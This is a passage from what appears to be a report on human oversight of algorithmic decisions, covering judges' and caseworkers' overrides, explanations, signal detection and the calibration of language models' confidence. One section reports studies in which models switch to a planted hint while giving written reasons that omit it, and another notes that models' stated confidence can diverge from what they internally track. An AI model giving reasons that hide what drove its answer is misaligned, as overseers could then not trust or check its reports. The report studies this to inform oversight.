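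A judge who is lenient towards a 19-year-old with a high risk score may accept that he is likely to offend again but think that young people should be treated less harshly. Her decision would then not be a prediction error. If the legislature agrees with her, it could build leniency towards the young into the recommendation, and the remaining overrides would then be better evidence of how well judges predict. If it disagrees, the dispute is about sentencing policy, and measuring accuracy cannot resolve it.

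The article that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) eventually published reached a similar conclusion. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other aims, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the article's simulations suggest that following every recommendation to avoid prison would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. This estimate assumes that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same scores. If judges had good information about them that the scores did not capture, the increase in reoffending would have been larger.

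Other departures are harder to defend. Judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most. The 2019 draft attributes this increase partly to black defendants' higher scores and partly to their receiving harsher sentences than white defendants with the same scores.

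An office can also create a racial gap even when no individual official treats people differently by race. Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because some decision-makers followed the recommendations more often than others. If a judge in a mostly white county follows 90% of them and a judge in a mostly Black county follows 60%, white defendants will get lenient bail more often than Black defendants with the same scores, even if each judge treats both groups alike.

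The European Commission experiment that the EDPS cites tested more directly whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes how 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

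Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, whereas the "fair" system ignored both attributes. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

As the EDPS noted, professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into a preference for men. The generic system also pushed choices against Italians.

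But the professionals did not always follow the recommendations. Even when one applicant had a clearly better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and those who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality tended to choose applicants who matched. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair system partly to follow their own discriminatory preferences. These preferences had about as much influence with an AI system as without one. Most participants would have earned more by accepting every recommendation from either system.

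The experiment shows that an official can fail to correct a system's bias and also add her own. However, the participants were not public officials, and they chose between two strangers with six listed characteristics, so they had little chance to use the outside information that might justify an override.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Officials seem to do better when the machine's facts are wrong and they can check them. The clearest case comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Since 2016, staff there who answer reports of child abuse and neglect have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, which a program calculates from the county's records on the family. The worker decides whether to send someone to investigate. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, and a worker who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

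For a time after the launch, an undetected technical fault miscalculated some of the program's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated this as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They worked out what each score should have been and looked at how staff had responded.

Workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. They had some families investigated despite displayed scores of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, and the social workers who visited judged that more than half of those families needed services.

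The county's investigations also became better targeted after it introduced the tool. The share that led to services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that turned out to concern a family with an open case rose from 19% to 23%. Other changes over the same period could explain some of this.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, in its summary of the research, emphasises that the staff could look up the correct information themselves. Many reviewers lack this advantage. Suppose the program overlooks three earlier reports about a family and displays a score of 12. A worker who opens the family's history will see the reports and can reasonably ignore the score. She would find it much harder to notice that the program had counted the reports but given them too little weight.

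The findings also exclude families whom nobody visited, so they would not include any cases where workers overrode a correct high score and left a child in danger.

Researchers have also disagreed about how the staff's decisions affected racial disparities. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions and interviewed workers. They found a 9% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and estimated that it would have been 20% if decisions had followed the score alone. The workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for the score's limitations.

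County officials called the research hypothetical because workers could always override the tool, the Associated Press reported. The objection has some merit, because a score from 1 to 20 can't be turned into a decision until someone picks a cut-off, and the size of the gap under the algorithm alone depends on that choice.

An earlier evaluation for the county by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University found that the racial gap in opening cases narrowed after the tool's launch, which suggested that the tool helped. This need not contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers using the tool with the tool alone rather than with workers who had no tool. Workers using the tool could be fairer than either. The studies also measure different steps, since the county opens a case only after an investigation.

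Neither result shows that the smaller gap was closer to the correct gap. To find out, the county would need to know how many children in each group were in danger, including those it never investigated.

### People and AI across many experiments

The field studies cover a handful of American systems. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled a broader set of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. This second gap was 0.23 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small.

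The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. People and AI together usually did better than either alone only where people were more accurate than the AI on their own.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have improved greatly since then and now outperform people at more tasks, so overrides are likely to do harm on average in more offices. However, most participants worked from the same material as the AI. A caseworker who has met the claimant has information the AI lacks, so the averages may underestimate what she can add.

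### Telling good overrides from bad ones

In the successful overrides in Allegheny County and among the stronger bail judges, the official knew something that the score omitted or got wrong, and that information helped predict the outcome. Many of the harmful overrides also relied on outside information, such as an out-of-state address or a shocking case from the day before, but it predicted little. Telling officials to use their judgment encourages both successful and harmful overrides.

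An office could separate them by requiring a short reason for each override and then checking the results. In the case of the official who overrode 300 of 1,000 recommendations and raised errors from 100 to 300, independent caseworkers could re-examine every claim she overrode, using the full evidence, and sort the claims by the reason she gave.

| Reason given | Overrides | Recommendation was wrong | Recommendation was right | Change in errors |
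|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fact was missing from the file or wrong | 60 | 42 | 18 | 24 fewer |
| The claimant's manner at interview | 90 | 5 | 85 | 80 more |
| General disagreement | 150 | 3 | 147 | 144 more |

If the office had accepted only the first kind of override, it would have made 76 errors, fewer than the program made alone. The official, who had seemed to make decisions worse, would have improved them, although she would have overridden only 60 recommendations instead of 300.

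The office could also add the missing facts to the file so that the program can use them next time. If 20 of the 42 mistakes arose because the program never requested physiotherapists' reports, making it request them would also help claimants whose files no official questioned. The official would then have fewer useful overrides to make, and her success rate might fall only because the program had improved.

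Officials also need to learn how their overrides turned out. The professionals in the European experiment complained that they got no such feedback and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A caseworker who never hears how a claim turned out cannot discover that a claimant's manner misleads her. Sending her the results of the re-examined claims would take the office little extra work once it had done the checking.

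If officials must choose from a list of accepted reasons, those who want to override for some other reason will learn which box to tick. The office should therefore ask for the fact and its source, such as "physiotherapist's letter of 3 May, not in the file". The list should also leave room for facts that nobody foresaw. Where the law allows mercy or leniency, officials should be able to record it as their reason, so that the office does not count the override as a mistake about the facts.

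## Do explanations show an official when to override?

Staff in Allegheny County caught wrong scores because they could open a family's history and see what the program had missed. Most officials have less information, so suppliers often add an explanation to the recommendation. Most experiments so far suggest that these explanations don't improve human review. Many people expect them to, and the EDPS lists this expectation as a mistaken assumption about oversight in TechDispatch (2025).

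A caseworker needs an explanation of a refusal before the letter goes out, to find out whether the refusal is wrong. The claimant needs one afterwards, to decide what to dispute, which is the purpose of the legal right to an explanation. The engineer who maintains the software needs to know how it behaves across thousands of claims, to repair it. An explanation that suits one of them may be useless to another. If the program gives weight to claimants' postcodes, the engineer can spot that fault in a list of weights, but the caseworker cannot learn from the list whether this claimant can walk 50 metres.

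*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that any form of explanation made citizens trust an algorithm's recommendation more. A police force may welcome that, but a claimant who trusts a wrong refusal has less reason to appeal. The caseworker, who works while the system is handling real cases, has the best chance of preventing the harm. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) call this period "run time" in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*.

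### Five explanations of one wrong refusal

Suppose page 31 of the warehouse worker's file is a hospital note. It records that she could walk 80 metres before her injury and now stops in severe pain after 30. The software picks out the 80-metre figure and recommends a refusal.

| Form of explanation | What the caseworker sees | What it reveals about the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Walking distance counted most towards refusal, followed by recent earnings | Which fact mattered, but not that the software has it wrong |
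| Similar past cases | Three refused claimants with back injuries who could walk 75 to 90 metres | Nothing, because the program matched them to the wrong figure |
| Counterfactual | The recommendation would be an award if she could walk less than 50 metres | That this one fact decides the claim and is worth checking |
| Written reasons | A paragraph explaining that she can walk 80 metres and so fails the test | The figure the software used, in what reads like a finished decision |
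| Cited evidence | "80 metres", with a link to the sentence on page 31 | The mistake itself, once she reads the sentence |

The counterfactual and the citation work well together because they show her what to check and where. But the citation helps only with this kind of mistake. If page 31 correctly recorded 80 metres in March, and a physiotherapist's report on page 140 recorded 30 metres in May, the link would lead to an accurate sentence and she would probably approve the refusal.

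### More agreement with right and wrong advice alike

Most of the well-known experiments date from 2020 to 2023. Participants were usually members of the public doing short online tasks, with AI that was simulated or far weaker than today's. The accuracy figures are therefore out of date, though people may still behave in much the same way.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive or negative, and to answer reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test. For the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

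The highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. For example, one book review began with praise and ended in disappointment. The AI wrongly classed it as positive and highlighted the praise, so a hurried reader could miss the complaint.

For the law school questions, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, including short arguments for the wrong answers. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, people who read the argument for it did worse than people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. This matters more now than in 2020, because a language model can write such an argument for almost any decision in seconds.

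When the AI was unsure, the researchers also tried showing people the case for its second most likely answer. People then agreed less readily with doubtful recommendations, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Making the official think first

People may glance at an explanation without thinking about it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca and colleagues, tested ways of making them think. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right for three meals in four. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others had to click for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

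| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice at once followed it 64% of the time, and those who had to think first followed it 48% of the time. That is an improvement, but both groups still did much worse on these meals than people without AI. Total accuracy also barely changed, so thinking first must have lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. This works out to a drop from about 72% to 67%.

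Even careful study of the explanations could not have exposed the AI's mistakes. Whenever the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and explained why a different one should be replaced. Participants had to look at the picture again to find the missed ingredient. Similarly, a caseworker would have to return to the file if the software had overlooked page 140.

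Participants who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. If an office lets its staff choose the interface they like most, they may therefore perform worse in those cases.

A more recent trial with doctors casts doubt on the benefit of thinking first. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 doctors and final-year medical students classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but steadily lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 0% on the last ten.

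On those last ten, the participants who had judged first got 52% right in their final answers, and the others got 65%. The first group's initial judgments had not become significantly worse during the trial, so some of these doctors changed correct answers to agree with an AI that was always wrong. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable.

Real software seldom fails so completely, and this AI gave no reasons the doctors could have checked. But the result weakens the case for relying on a first view as protection. Recording one is still a good way to measure the software's influence.

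### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves. Many will accept the answer unchecked if checking takes about as much work as the task, but more will check if it is much easier.

Researchers used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations help people reject an AI's wrong answers. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large mazes, where following the path is far easier than searching for the exit, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they could see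 the path.

When the explanation gave the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. Written reasons have a similar drawback, because the caseworker must check each statement against the file herself. People accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus for each correct answer was 50 cents instead of one cent, so the reward for being right matters as well as the effort of checking.

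In one version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and software that can detect where its path crosses a wall would not have to recommend that exit. A claims office could still use a milder form of the idea, in which a separate program checks whether each cited page contains the figure attributed to it and marks the recommendation in red if it does not.

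Fok and Weld (2023) concluded more broadly, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Their paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. The combination beat both in only three of the other 24, and in those three it had also done so when people saw just a recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they were working from published results.

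They give two reasons why a description of the AI's reasoning often fails to help. The AI may make a bad decision for a credible reason, as with the book review. It may also be right for a bad reason, and the official may then reject a correct answer or have to work it out from scratch.

One valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every path. Similarly, one reliable report that the claimant stops at 30 metres may be enough to justify an award, but no single page can justify a refusal, because another page may contradict it. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with refusals, which do the most harm when they are wrong.

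### Evidence from professionals and language models

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in total. They concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but often do too little to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations could encourage misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff.

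In one of these experiments, radiologists saw coloured maps of the areas that had influenced an AI's reading of a mammogram. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the maps tended to lead to overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

Only three of the 35 experiments concerned public administration. The review also excluded conference papers, which are common in this field, and selected studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so it may have missed some settings in which explanations help. Raees and Papangelis found more mixed results in their 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Attempts to improve reliance, through explanations or other means, had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no explicit effect in six. But 20 of the 22 studies used novices as participants.

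In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system, some of them with explanations. The officers tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and the explanations did not increase their trust. This suggests that the officers were not deferring blindly to the system. But an officer who accepts advice because it confirms what she already thinks is unlikely to notice when both she and the software are wrong.

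People sometimes avoid explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. Caseworkers have no such bonus, but a target for completed files could give them a similar reason to avoid explanations.

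In a second experiment in the same work, people undervalued explanations even when the explanations complemented their private information and improved their decisions. An explanation may keep a caseworker who has met the claimant from double counting facts that the score already reflects.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment in which people evaluated ideas with a language model's help. They became more likely to follow the model's recommendations even without a written explanation, but explanations increased the effect, particularly when the model recommended rejecting an idea. Some of those recommendations were wrong. Caseworkers might take more care over a person's income, but if they did not, written explanations would do the most harm to people whom the software had wrongly refused.

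### Better detection, or just more overrides

If overrides rise after an office adds explanations, officials may have become better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or they may have become readier to report an error on the same evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these two causes using signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people notice faint signals. The first is a change in sensitivity, and the second is a change in response bias.

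*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual formulas. If H is the share of wrong recommendations that she overrides, and F the share of right ones that she overrides, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is about −1.28. A higher d′ means she is better at telling right from wrong, and a lower c means she overrides more readily.

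Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommended refusals are wrong. One hypothetical explanation makes the caseworker more suspicious of every recommendation, while another lets her check the facts.

| | Wrong refusals overridden (of 100) | Right refusals overridden (of 900) | Errors left | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 90 | 140 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Explanation that makes her suspicious | 70 | 202 | 232 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
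| Explanation that lets her check | 70 | 32 | 62 | 2.33 | 0.64 |

Both explanations help her stop 70 wrong refusals instead of 50, so they would look equally good if the office counted only the errors she caught. The explanation that makes her suspicious would look better if the office counted only overrides, although it leaves nearly four times as many errors as the other.

If a wrongful refusal again does ten times as much harm as a wrongful award, the suspicious caseworker still reduces the total harm from 590 units to 502. But the office could achieve this without explanations, by adding one sentence to the staff manual. It needs a good explanation to reduce the total to 332 units, as the caseworker who can check does.

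The highlights in the beer reviews probably also changed response bias, but in the other direction, by making people more willing to agree with the AI. Some of the benefit of thinking first may also have come from a change in response bias, since people seem to have done worse when the AI was right.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar change in AI reviewers. They had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how the recommending system had supposedly checked its choice. The reviewers caught over 99% of the mistakes, however detailed the account was. But the share of correct recommendations rejected by the most affected model rose from 58% with no account to 96% as the accounts became more detailed. The two most advanced models hardly changed. Labelling each customer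 review with its restaurant's name greatly reduced the problem.

These reviewers were models, and they always had the evidence of a mistake in front of them, which reviewers in a claims office often don't. But an office that uses one model to check another could make the same error in judging the checker, by counting the wrong awards it catches and overlooking the correct awards it blocks.

### When the written reasons are not the real ones

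A language model's written reasons may have little to do with what produced its recommendation. The model writes a small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece to fit what came before, so reasons written after the recommendation only have to fit it. Putting the reasoning first lets it influence the recommendation, but something else in the file may still influence both without being mentioned. Training can make this worse by rewarding reasons that people find convincing, because raters usually cannot tell whether the reasons are accurate.

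Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are complete by planting a hint in a question, such as a note that favours one answer. Models often switch to the hinted answer and then give reasons that do not mention the hint. Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer do this too, though not always. Their written reasoning is often informative, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone when it leaves something out.

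The warehouse worker's file might contain an old letter from another department that calls her "uncooperative". The model might recommend refusal because of that letter but explain it with a sensible paragraph about walking distance. An engineer could test for this by removing the letter from a copy of the file and running the claim again. If the recommendation changed to an award, the explanation left out a factor that affected the recommendation. A caseworker with four and a half minutes per claim cannot run this test herself, but the office could run it overnight on a sample of claims.

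Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether the official can verify the model's answer matters more than whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what really produced the answer. This is largely right for the walking test. If the evidence establishes that the claimant can walk 80 metres without severe pain, the rule excludes her, whatever led the model to recommend a refusal.

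The argument is weaker for a hardship payment, where the official has discretion. A model biased against one group of claimants could support every refusal with true statements, and a caseworker who checked those statements one file at a time would find nothing wrong.

### What the caseworker would need on her screen

An explanation gives the caseworker a good reason to override only if it leads her to evidence about the claimant, rather than only describing how the program works. She must also be able to read that evidence in much less time than the roughly 36 minutes it takes to decide the claim from the full file. Because a refusal is hard to verify from one page, she also needs to see evidence against the refusal. Fok and Weld similarly suggest that to check which of a maze's three exits is nearest, a person would need to see the shortest path to each exit, not just to the one the AI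 recommends.

In the claim office, a simple word search could find every passage in the 200 pages that mentions walking, distance or pain. The search should be separate from the model so that they don't both miss the same page. The table compares the search with a single citation for four possible mistakes. The times are rough guesses.

| What went wrong | One cited page (1 minute) | Every passage on walking (4 minutes) |
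|---|---|---|
| The software took the old figure from page 31 | She finds it | She finds it |
| Page 31 was right in March, but page 140 records 30 metres in May | She misses it | She finds it |
| She can walk 80 metres, but in severe pain after the first ten | She finds it only if page 31 mentions the pain | She probably finds it, but has to judge how severe the pain is |
| The physiotherapist's report never reached the office | She misses it | She misses it, unless the screen also lists unanswered requests |

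Spending four minutes on each check is practical for proposed refusals but not for every claim. On a day with 100 claims, ten of them proposed refusals, checking the refusals would take her 40 minutes, while checking all 100 claims would take 400 of her 450 minutes. When Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each, many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases.

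She also has to know enough to recognise a mistake. A new caseworker might read that the claimant "mobilises 80 m with two rests" and not realise that the rests could matter.

The office can test the screen by planting wrong refusals among real ones, as it might to test its reviewers. It can also compare caseworkers who have the search results with those who do not.

No explanation based on the file would reveal what a missing physiotherapist's report contains. But a caseworker who phoned the claimant before refusing the claim would probably learn within a few minutes that she had seen a physiotherapist.

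## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A caseworker cannot phone every claimant, so she needs to know which recommendations to doubt. If the software gave a reliable probability that each one was correct, she could spend her time on the refusals most likely to be wrong. Researchers test these probabilities in two ways, and software can pass either test and fail the other. The first test checks whether the probabilities match how often the software is right. The second checks whether its wrong answers get lower probabilities than its right ones.

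### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a program recommends awarding or refusing each of 100 claims, states 90% confidence in every recommendation, and is right on 70. The gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, called the calibration gap, is 20 points, so the program is badly overconfident. When a program's confidence varies between answers, researchers usually group the answers into confidence bands, measure the gap in each band and take a weighted average, called the expected calibration error.

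The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, the 70 right answers contribute 0.01 each and the 30 wrong ones 0.81 each, which averages 0.25. A program that gave 50% every time would have scored the same. Stating 70% on every claim would have scored 0.21, the lowest score possible with a single figure.

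But giving every claim a confidence of 70%, even if that is accurate on average, does not help the caseworker find the 30 mistakes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, make the same point with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which the third program below can do.

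| Program | Confidence | Right answers | Calibration gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% on all 100 claims | 70 | 20 points | 0.25 |
| Calibrated but useless | 70% on all 100 | 70 | None | 0.21 |
| Calibrated and useful | 90% on 50 claims, 50% on the other 50 | 45 and 25 | None | 0.17 |

With the third program, the caseworker can review the 50 doubtful claims, which contain 25 of the 30 mistakes. The area under the curve, which VioGén's team used to test its risk scores, also measures how well a program's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. When a right and a wrong answer have the same confidence, the pair counts as half. The first two programs score 0.5, no better than chance, and the third scores about 0.74.

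A model's confidence can also be informative even when it is badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. On the 87 problems that proved to be clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% on every problem. However, it solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. This is only rough evidence that its ranking was informative, because there were few successes and some of the problems were closely related.

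An office can often correct overconfidence if it has enough past claims with known answers. If recommendations marked 90% prove right 70% of the time, the screen can display 70% instead. The figure then matches the actual accuracy, but it is no better at separating right recommendations from wrong ones. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) adjusted the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated on a dataset about humour. The calibration error fell from 33 points to three, but the Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, close to the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%.

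### Chance, missing facts and unfamiliar cases

A probability of 30% can arise for different reasons. Sometimes the outcome is still open when the official decides. Whether a defendant returns to court may depend on a bus breaking down in six weeks' time, which no file could show today. In other cases the answer already exists but the office lacks the facts to know it, as with whether the warehouse worker can walk 50 metres without severe pain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the standard terms, "aleatoric" for uncertainty inherent in the question and "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

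Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models also often go wrong on questions very different from the text they learned from. In a claim office, such a question might involve a claimant with a rare nerve disease that appears in none of the past claims.

| Source of doubt | Example | What a risk score registers | What would reduce the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
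| Chance | Whether a released defendant will return to court | The usual frequency, if the score is calibrated | Nothing before the event |
| Missing facts | The physiotherapist's report never arrived | Only the average for people with similar records | Getting the report |
| Unfamiliar case | A disease absent from past claims | Usually nothing, since the score treats her like anyone else | Someone who knows the disease |

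A single probability does not show whether a model is uncertain because the evidence conflicts or because some of it is missing. Suppose a model gives two claimants each a 30% chance of being entitled. One has a complete file in which two doctors disagree, while the other's hospital records never arrived. A phone call could settle the second claim but probably not the first. The screen that displays the probability would therefore be more useful if it also showed which documents are missing and how many similar past claims there are.

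For many scores in use, nobody has published even the basic calibration. Citing a 2022 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few validation studies of criminal justice scores include it. Most studies give the area under the curve, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 in a review of six pretrial tools. That measure depends only on the order in which a tool ranks people. If a tool doubled every defendant's estimated risk, from 5% to 10% and from 20% to 40%, its area under the curve would not change. A judge could know that the tool ranks defendants fairly well without knowing whether "40%" means 40 people in 100 or 20. Any rule that uses a probability threshold to decide whom to jail or release depends on that information.

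### Three sources of a language model's confidence

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a question has lettered options, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well for ordinary text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. It also works badly when the model reasons first. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually commit to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the probability of the final answer. For example, the word "refuse" is almost certain to follow a page of arguments for refusing a claim, even if the arguments are weak.

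An office can avoid the problem of wording by measuring how often a model's repeated answers agree. The office runs the same claim 20 times with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. If 14 of the 20 recommend refusal, the confidence in refusal is 70%. This takes about 20 times as much computing as a single answer. If a report is missing from the claim, all 20 answers may still agree and be wrong, because running the claim again doesn't supply the report.

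The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as part of its answer, for example "85%". This works even when the supplier does not reveal token probabilities. However, the model may be able to report its confidence more accurately than it does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the models' internal computation brought the two closer together, but an office that rents a model over the internet usually lacks the access to do this.

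Small models are particularly poor at stating confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. An office that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep medical records private, can usually read those probabilities and should prefer them.

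### Early promise, and what later training did

Much of the early optimism came from multiple-choice tests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. That matters for a claim office, where the right answer may be to ask for more evidence.

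Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The predicted chance rose when the researchers supplied a relevant document, as it should. But the predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions at first, but less so after the company trained it further on human feedback. Even so, it was much better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the American medical licensing exam, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96%, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

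Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar pattern in the agreement among repeated answers. They tested base models, which have learned only to predict text, and models trained further to follow instructions. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. Training models to follow instructions by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, broke this calibration, and so did having them reason before answering.

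Their explanation is that good calibration helps a base model predict its training text. If the model gave answers meaning "Paris" a 70% probability on questions where they were right only 60% of the time, it could predict the text better by lowering that probability. Training tends to make such easy corrections. But the model can make this one only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with that answer. It often cannot do so when a long chain of reasoning comes first. Most models an office would buy have had instruction training, and many reason at length, so the office cannot assume they keep the base model's calibration.

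The best recent models can still do well when asked to state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Some required calculation or picturing moving objects. Others asked for an exact word from a book or something no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

| | Brier score |
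|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 at its standard setting | 0.117 |
| Guessing at random and stating 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same company, but Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models in the test, did worst. An office that switches to a cheaper version could therefore get much less useful confidence figures. The scores also reward accuracy, because a model that is usually right and usually confident will get a low Brier score even if it cannot spot its few mistakes. Good results on short questions may not carry over to harder work, as the 62% average in the mathematics study suggests.

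### Why models learn to guess

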